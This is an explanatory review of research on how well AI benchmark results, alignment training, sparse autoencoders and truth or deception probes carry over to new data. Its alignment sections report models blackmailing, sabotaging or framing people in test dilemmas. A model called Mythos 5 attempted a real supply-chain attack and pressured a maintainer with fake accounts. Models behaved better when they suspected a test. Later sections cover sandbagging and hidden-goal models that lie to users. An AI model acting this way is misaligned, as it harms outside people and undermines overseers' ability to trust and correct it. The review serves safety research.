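Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of five older models got wrong and at least three of four people got right. For each question they wrote variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, but require the same skill. The right answer can differ between variants, so the test compares whether the models' answers are correct. The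 final set has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants.

Each model answered all 544 questions six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on at least one of four tries, on all four tries, and on all 16 tries for a family (four tries at each version). The table shows four of the models.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
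|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but they got all 16 answers in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. The family score combines inconsistency between tries at the same question and inconsistency between versions of it. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the missing points came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

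GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers over four tries at the same question only about 0.4% of the time. Each family has four questions, so these mixtures can explain at most about two of the 7.6 points it lost. The rest came from questions it consistently failed, even though it could always answer another version from the same family.

A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail all four versions of a question together, but this was uncommon. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions were independent. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one version. The models therefore usually had the necessary skill, but whether they applied it correctly depended on details of the question.

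The same details often caused trouble for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three versions combined. The models may share a weakness, or the edit may have made the question harder in a way the researchers didn't notice. They had checked this family by hand, but the human volunteers answered only the original questions, so there is no direct evidence of how hard people find the variants.

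The original questions were about as hard for the models as the variants. Among the 12 best models, the share of questions answered correctly on all four tries differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between originals and variants. The originals were new, so no model could have memorised them from earlier tests. Of the 18 models, 16 were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But because the researchers selected questions that earlier models had failed, the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

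About 73% of the wrong answers involved errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with symbolic ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, the share of families with 16 right answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual tasks.

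In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers changed its key condition. This resembles the shortcuts image classifiers take, since the familiar wording usually goes with the textbook answer but doesn't determine it.

### Shortcuts in pictures

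Yang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by starting from errors. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. Collect the questions that GPT-4o got wrong in existing tests of image understanding. There were 11,225 of these among 55,911 questions.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious feature might explain, then have people check its suggestions. This left 194 questions.
3. Describe two scenes for each question, one with the suspected feature and one without it, that have the same right answer. If an umbrella had misled the model into reporting rain, both scenes would be sunny and only one would contain an umbrella.
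4. Generate ten pictures of each scene.
5. Keep the question if the feature reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

The result is 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. None of the 15 models tested beat random guessing on the original pictures, which would score 40.7%. The best score was 37.9%, from versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

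The low scores are partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. Every original picture had already misled GPT-4o, so its score of 15.3% on them and the low scores of similar models are unsurprising. The generated pictures reduce this problem. The best score on them was o4-mini's 51.5%, still far below its 82.0% on ordinary questions. But the ordinary questions are not paired with the misleading ones, so a stricter comparison would use the generated pictures without the feature. Even that would need new pictures, because the researchers kept only questions where the feature had made a large difference.

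The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so 37.9% doesn't measure current ability. Newer models are much more consistent on images. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly all 16 times in 90.2% of vision families, but Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 62.4%. Those questions test perception in general and don't isolate spurious features. The errors about removed objects in *Seeing without Looking* suggest that some shortcuts persist in newer models.

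Yang and colleagues also tried to make models less dependent on spurious features. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect overall. Instructing the model to look for misleading features and ignore them helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training produced the largest gain. A small Qwen model trained on generated pictures with misleading features improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of spurious correlation absent from its training data.

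That test covered only about 25 kinds of correlation, but it suggests that a model can learn to rely less on shortcuts in general. The model's overall performance fell by 14%, probably because shortcuts often help on ordinary pictures. Removing non-causal features from Nastl and Hardt's tables also lowered performance.

### Does alignment training carry over?

The same question applies to conduct, meaning what a model does when it can act, for example by sending emails or running programs. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations they didn't foresee. But a model could learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the training examples.

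In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can advance its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one test, they changed only the AI system's name in the sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than as "Claude", so its good conduct depended partly on a name that should not matter.

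The researchers attribute the misbehaviour to gaps in training. Most of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. To find out which examples would fill these gaps, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of additional data and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three dilemmas.

| Additional training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
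|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice examples, unlike in the test, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI only talks. Yet these examples worked as well as a body of text 28 times the size that closely matched the test.

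Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on matching dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, whereas the model trained on advice did better than the others. Training on matching dilemmas also made the original test less useful, because a low score on it no longer indicated good conduct in general. Developers have a similar problem when they choose a model's settings using data from the test environment.

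The quality of the training examples also seems to matter, so their difference from the test may not fully explain the results. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. For the matching dilemmas, including explicit reasoning lowered the rate from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models need to learn why an action is right, although the researchers don't fully understand why their methods work.

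Other kinds of training also carried over to new situations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary training conversations also helped slightly, perhaps because it made the conversations look more like situations in which the model can act.

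All these results come from a limited set of tests, mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models. In a more recent and less encouraging assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

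### Replaying an attack

Researchers can also use paired tests to check an explanation of a model's conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran such tests after an incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

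In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought they were simulated characters in the exercise. If so, evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have made it stop.

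*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction. During long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work, because the full record is too long for it to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that it could not harm anyone. In separate runs with the same summaries, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether the attack would harm a real person.

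The added information changed the model's answers but not its conduct. With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

This means a simple lack of information does not explain the attacks in the replays. Mythos 5 had the relevant facts and could use them to answer questions, but it still attacked. It was not simply ignoring the summary either, because the added prohibition stopped most of the attacks. The researchers never tested the prohibition without the 16 facts, so it is unclear whether the prohibition would have worked alone.

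The result doesn't show what Mythos 5 believed during the attack. Editing the summary changes what the model reads, but the model may not believe the edited version. In some runs, it continued to describe the maintainer as simulated even when this contradicted the summary. It may have attacked because of a false belief that evidence didn't correct, or it may have attacked regardless of its beliefs and produced this one as a justification. To tell which, researchers would have to change or measure the belief itself, perhaps with probes that read the model's activations.

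Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model's goal of completing the task biases its conclusions. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 used the 15 arguments more often than any other model tested. These findings are good evidence of bias, but they don't show that the biased conclusion caused the attack.

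The replays were themselves simulated, and if Mythos 5 noticed this, it had some reason to doubt the statement that the maintainer was real. In a larger set of simulated tasks, however, the model wrote in its reasoning in less than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so such doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

That larger set contained 100 scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

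The two models with a rate of zero gave different reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if they were removed. Claude Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But newer Claude models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. The lower rates could therefore reflect better values, or conduct that would change without signs of a test.

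## Do explanations and probes built on one kind of data hold on another?

A probe could help settle what Mythos 5 believed during its attack, but only if the probe works in situations unlike those it was trained on. Explanations of a network's internals have the same limitation. If researchers test an explanation only on the examples they used to find it, it may describe those examples and not the network.

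### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear case in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, they ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read the ten that activated the neuron most strongly.

The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of various songs. The top passages from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern.

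Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences they examined, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own.

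Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's representations, which place similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. As a geographical analogy, the northernmost places in Italy are Alpine villages, while those in Egypt are on the coast. Each group has an obvious pattern because neighbouring places tend to be alike, but "north" does not mean mountains or sea.

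Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. A given word became steadily more or less common along a given neuron in 27% of the cases tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. In about 6% of cases, the word followed the same trend in both datasets. That is roughly twice the rate expected by chance, but far below the rate in either dataset alone.

Besides trying a second dataset, it is useful to test an explanation method on an untrained network, whose weights are random. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and heat maps can give plausible explanations even of such networks. They also note that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar data.

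### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stands for one concept. If so, a classifier that uses the right features should keep working when the topic or language of the text changes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, as part of a study of 113 classification tasks. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and trained two kinds of probe using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. One kind used the raw activations, and the other used the few SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

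For eight tasks, the researchers trained SAE probes and probes on raw activations on ordinary data, then tested them on 300 shifted examples. Two tasks used harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. Three changed the language of the text, and the other three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The probes on raw activations generalised better overall. SAE probes had no consistent advantage on unshifted data either. When the researchers used validation scores to choose between SAE probes and five standard methods, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

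Some of the chosen features were spurious, but this explains only part of the failure. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in another language. One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in the entailment task. In a third task, which asked whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

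In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept: whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to find individual SAE features in Gemma 2 that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On new SQuAD examples, the best features were right about 80% of the time and linear probes on raw activations about 90%.

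They then applied both to four other datasets:

- **Equations:** several features and the linear probe did well at detecting sums with an undefined variable, such as $n \times t$ when only $n$ and $u$ have values.
- **IDK, a dataset in the style of SQuAD:** a few of the top features matched the linear probe.
- **Celebrities:** some features did fairly well at distinguishing questions about the age of a famous actor from questions about an unknown person, but the linear probe did badly.
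- **Yes-or-no questions:** the features transferred poorly.

Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. At an earlier layer, the SAE contained good features for three of the other datasets, but the standard search on SQuAD missed them. Features and probes trained on the yes-or-no dataset often transferred worse. Its unanswerable examples came from pairing passages with questions about similar passages, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

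Editing a prompt changes SAE features in partly systematic ways. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied 27 SAEs from several families of language model, using 1,000 English prompts and six kinds of edit to their context, presentation, punctuation or wording. Each kind of edit shifted activity between features in a characteristic way, and the pattern reappeared on prompts that weren't used to select the features. Two groups of researchers have proposed different causes for systematic changes like these.

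### A dictionary that no longer fits

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that the model uses different directions on new data. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector $h$ as

$$\hat h = Wz + b,$$

where $z$ lists how active each feature is, the columns of the dictionary $W$ are the features' directions, and $b$ is a constant. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input. On any one kind of text, activations are large in only a few directions, and training fits $W$ to those. On another kind of text, the important directions may be different.

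To measure the mismatch, Lim and colleagues compare two sets of $r$ directions, those in which the new activations are largest on average and those that are most prominent in the dictionary. If $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ are the matrices that project onto these two sets, the faithfulness gap is

$$\Delta = \| \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \|_F,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. With $r = 1$ and an angle $\theta$ between the two directions, the gap is $\sqrt{2}\,\sin\theta$. It is 0 if they coincide and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

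Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first is that if the dictionary matches the main directions of the familiar data, the gap is at most proportional to the change in the activations' second moments (the averages of their squares and products). This bound is weaker if the familiar data have no sharp boundary between the main directions and the rest. The second bound concerns how much of the new activations is lost because it lies outside the dictionary's main directions. Any gap raises this loss above the minimum for $r$ directions, by an amount between two fixed multiples of the squared gap.

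For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with an average square of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. A dictionary with only one direction has an average squared reconstruction error of at least 1, which it reaches when its direction lies along the first dimension. The error rises to 1.75 if the direction is 30 degrees away from the first dimension, and to 4 if it is 90 degrees away.

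The researchers' repair needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data. It leaves the encoder alone, so the same input still activates the same features by the same amounts. Only the directions in the dictionary change:

1. Rotate the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activations. Many rotations achieve this, so choose the one that changes the dictionary least.
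2. Refit the directions by regression so that the features reconstruct the new activations better. Penalise directions that leave the new main directions or move far from the result of step 1.

The final dictionary is a weighted average of the two steps' results, with the weight chosen using further activations from the new data.

The table shows what each step contributed for a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts that tend to provoke false answers. The last column shows how far the model's score for its output falls when the researchers remove the 32 most important features. A larger fall suggests that these features affect the output more.

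| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing top features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Step 1 only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Step 2 only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Step 1 closed the gap completely but made the explanation less faithful by this measure, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a more faithful explanation. The theorems limit how much of the activation the dictionary loses, but they don't guarantee that the features it identifies are the ones that drive the output.

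Lim and colleagues tested the full repair on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, with recent web text, financial filings and the prompts from the table. It matched or beat retraining the dictionary on the new data in nearly all comparisons. The repair took under three seconds, while retraining took up to four hours. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of removing the top features rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

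These main comparisons cover only shifted data, so they don't measure how much the shift reduced faithfulness. In a separate experiment with a small artificial network, both the gap and the reconstruction error of the original dictionary grew as the shift became stronger. If researchers named a feature after studying its original direction, the name may not suit the direction it has after the repair. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's meaning or causal effect may change even if its activity stays the same.

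### A dictionary that was wrong from the start

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that SAEs learn wrong directions, and that the error shows when concepts appear in new combinations. They distinguish linear encoding from linear readability. A concept is linearly encoded if its presence adds a fixed direction to the activations, and linearly readable if a linear probe can detect it. The two can differ when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), though researchers often treat them as the same.

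An invented example with three concepts in two dimensions shows the difference. Concept A adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations, B adds $(0, 1)$ and C adds $(2, 1)$. At most two concepts are present at once.

| Concepts present | Activations |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (2, 1) |
| A and B | (1, 1) |
| A and C | (3, 1) |
| B and C | (2, 2) |

Every combination gives a different point, so the activations always determine whether A is present. But no linear probe can classify every combination correctly. The point for C alone is halfway between the points for "A and B" and "A and C", and a linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. A probe that gives a positive result at both ends therefore also gives one for C alone, where A is absent.

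Now suppose that the training data contain only "A and B" and "B and C". A probe can separate these perfectly with the rule that A is present if the two activations add up to less than 3. When A first occurs with C, the sum is 4, so the probe classifies A as absent, even though it was perfectly accurate on the combinations in the training data.

The number of dimensions needed depends on how researchers read the concepts. If $k$ of $d$ concepts are present at once, non-linear methods that look for the few concepts responsible need roughly

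$$k \ln\frac{d}{k}$$

dimensions, while linear methods that allow a small error need roughly

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{d}{k}.$$

For a million concepts with 100 present at once, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. A typical language model has around 4,000, which is enough only for non-linear methods. The formulas leave out constant factors, but in the researchers' simulations, non-linear recovery began to succeed at about twice the number of dimensions given by its formula. Here that would be about 1,840, still less than half of what a typical model has.

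SAEs are non-linear, so they could in principle succeed where linear probes fail. To see why they often don't, Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated between 50 and 10,000 concepts with known directions and withheld some combinations from training. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector $y$:

$$\min_h \ \tfrac12 \| y - Wh \|^2 + \lambda \| h \|_1.$$

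The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations from the features $h$, and the second favours solutions with few active features. An SAE replaces this calculation with an encoder that computes $h$ in one step, which is faster, but the result depends on the combinations of features in its training data.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations at every scale, so the problem is solvable. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with sparse coding hardly helped, because the dictionary's directions were themselves substantially wrong. More training data didn't close the gap either.

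An older method that alternates between sparse coding and updating the dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts, where it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to learn the right directions, so learning a good dictionary at the scale of a real language model is still an open problem.

The evidence from real models is weaker. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, probes on raw activations 95.6% and SAEs 94.6%. The simulations predict this order, but the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. No public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so nobody has observed this cause of failure directly in a language model.

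The two diagnoses are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If a good dictionary has become misaligned, adjusting it with some new activations should be enough. If its directions never matched the model's concepts, adjusting it may improve reconstruction without making the features more meaningful. The faithfulness gap doesn't distinguish these cases, because a new combination of concepts changes the activations' second moments, which can open a gap even if every direction in the dictionary is correct.

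### How far do truth probes transfer?

Researchers train linear probes for truth and deception directly on a model's activations, without needing a dictionary of features. The activations come from statements labelled true or false, or from honest and deceptive replies, and these examples determine which differences the probes can use.

Adding the word "not" to statements can reverse how a probe ranks true and false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer of the network onwards, they were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. These probes might detect whether the things a sentence mentions belong together. "Paris is not the capital of France" pairs Paris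 and France correctly but is false. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so a good score on the original statements was a poor guide to which layer to use.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared more kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Their statements were true by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by ethical standards. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. The probes also transferred to some earlier tests of deception, but they failed almost completely on two new ones, with an AUC of about 0.55:

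- **Sycophantic lying:** the model answers a science question correctly when nobody has suggested an answer, but switches after a user who claims expertise states a different one.
- **Inverted expectations:** the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectations and counts as the lie.

The second test separates being true from being what the user expects, which usually go together. A probe trained on data from this test had an AUC of only 0.28 on the ordinary true and false statements.

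A probe can fail on new datasets even if the model has a general representation of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained only on that one. They conclude that some directions in the activations indicate truth in every setting and others only in some. A probe trained on one dataset can mix the two kinds, because both help on that dataset.

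The similarity between two probes' directions predicted how well one would work on the other's data. The ordinary measure, the cosine of the angle between them, accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. Ying and colleagues instead used

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure ignores differences between the probes in directions where the activations hardly vary, since those can't affect a classification. It accounted for 98% of the variation. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new data, which takes labels, so it explains transfer better than it forecasts it.

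Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on factual and similar statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base model of Llama-3.3-70B's family, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 in the version trained to be an assistant. A probe validated before assistant training may therefore need to be tested again afterwards.

The instructions used to produce a probe's training data also have a large effect on its performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing a separate probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but the researchers made these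 choices after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible if developers know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a training set can leave it unclear what a probe detects. In a simple game, the system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

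| Listener | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If the training data contain only conversations with allies, the secret value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer then have identical training data, so they are the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so if the probe's AUC for the truth is $a$, its AUC for the prescribed answer is $1 - a$. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It resembles a set of photographs where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

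Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model to play the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the low figure does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. Like the negated statements, the conversations with rivals are cases in which the two candidate labels differ.

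The second kind of probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Aliasing also doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals.

Comparisons between prompts can mislead in a similar way if researchers train a new probe for each prompt. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions with Llama-3.1-8B. New probes, each trained on conversations with allies, had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. The low scores made it look as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe trained on one reference prompt had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. With one wording, the new probe and the reference probe were both perfectly accurate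 on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

But keeping one probe isn't always better. When the model had to infer the secret value by comparing two quantities, a probe from the original game fell to 0.282, while new probes trained on both kinds of listener reached 1.000. The original game's prompt states the secret value, so the probe may just have read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of result and, where labelled examples exist, training on deceptive as well as honest cases. However, someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may have no labelled examples of deception.

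### Choosing which directions a probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ask whether a probe can transfer better if it uses only part of the activations. They trained probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, a model playing a trader may lie about insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm its account. In the third, a model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

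The ordinary role-play probe had an AUC of 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then trained probes on the new datasets using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations varied most. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the relevant information was present in those directions, but the role-play probe did not use it.

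To find which components transfer, Yoo and Skapars added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on some labelled examples from the new dataset. The weights still came from the role-play data alone. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough. The AUC rose to 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. These scores are an upper limit, and the method is not practical, because it uses labels from the new data to choose the components.

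Simple rules didn't find these components. The ones the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests that the probe's strongest evidence was specific to role-play. The components with the largest variance didn't work well on the two harder datasets either.

Automated descriptions of the components were more useful. The researchers gave a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would transfer. Nineteen components received the highest score given in both runs. A probe limited to these scored 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper limit. The method needs no data from the new setting, but the study covers only one model and one training dataset, and the result was modest on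 sandbagging, where the ordinary probe performed worst.

### Larger training sets and longer inputs

Another approach is to give probes far more examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembles 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, deception games and false reports about tool use. Half contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. Some of the paper's probes read a single position in the text, while others combine information from many positions and layers.

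The test data were very different from most of this material. Models worked through long programming and office tasks in simulated environments, in some runs with instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the model had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the text of the model's actions but not its reasoning.

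Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Each training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so this result shows the benefit of more examples, not of more varied ones. Probe design mattered for Kimi K3, one of the largest models, where probes that read many positions scored 0.98 and a simple linear probe scored 0.89. In the second collection of tasks, a general inserted question caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what to look for may not be able to choose the best question.

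The probes also detected lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, a hint made a model change an answer it otherwise gave consistently, much as in the sycophancy test of Ying and colleagues. For most of the larger models, the best probes were almost perfect. The models, the probes and the use of an inserted question also differed from the earlier study, so this success can't be attributed to the training data alone. The models' own probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to the inserted question were often as informative as the probes.

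In another test, the researchers used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and honest from another. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the remaining one.

One of the eight promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. When this version denied its goal to enterprise customers, the probe detected 94% of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to users of the free service, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in a sense, believe the denial in that setting, where it has no such goal. If so, the probe read the model's current state correctly, but a developer who tested only the free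 service would still have missed the hidden goal.

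## Can a model's internals predict its behaviour on unseen data?

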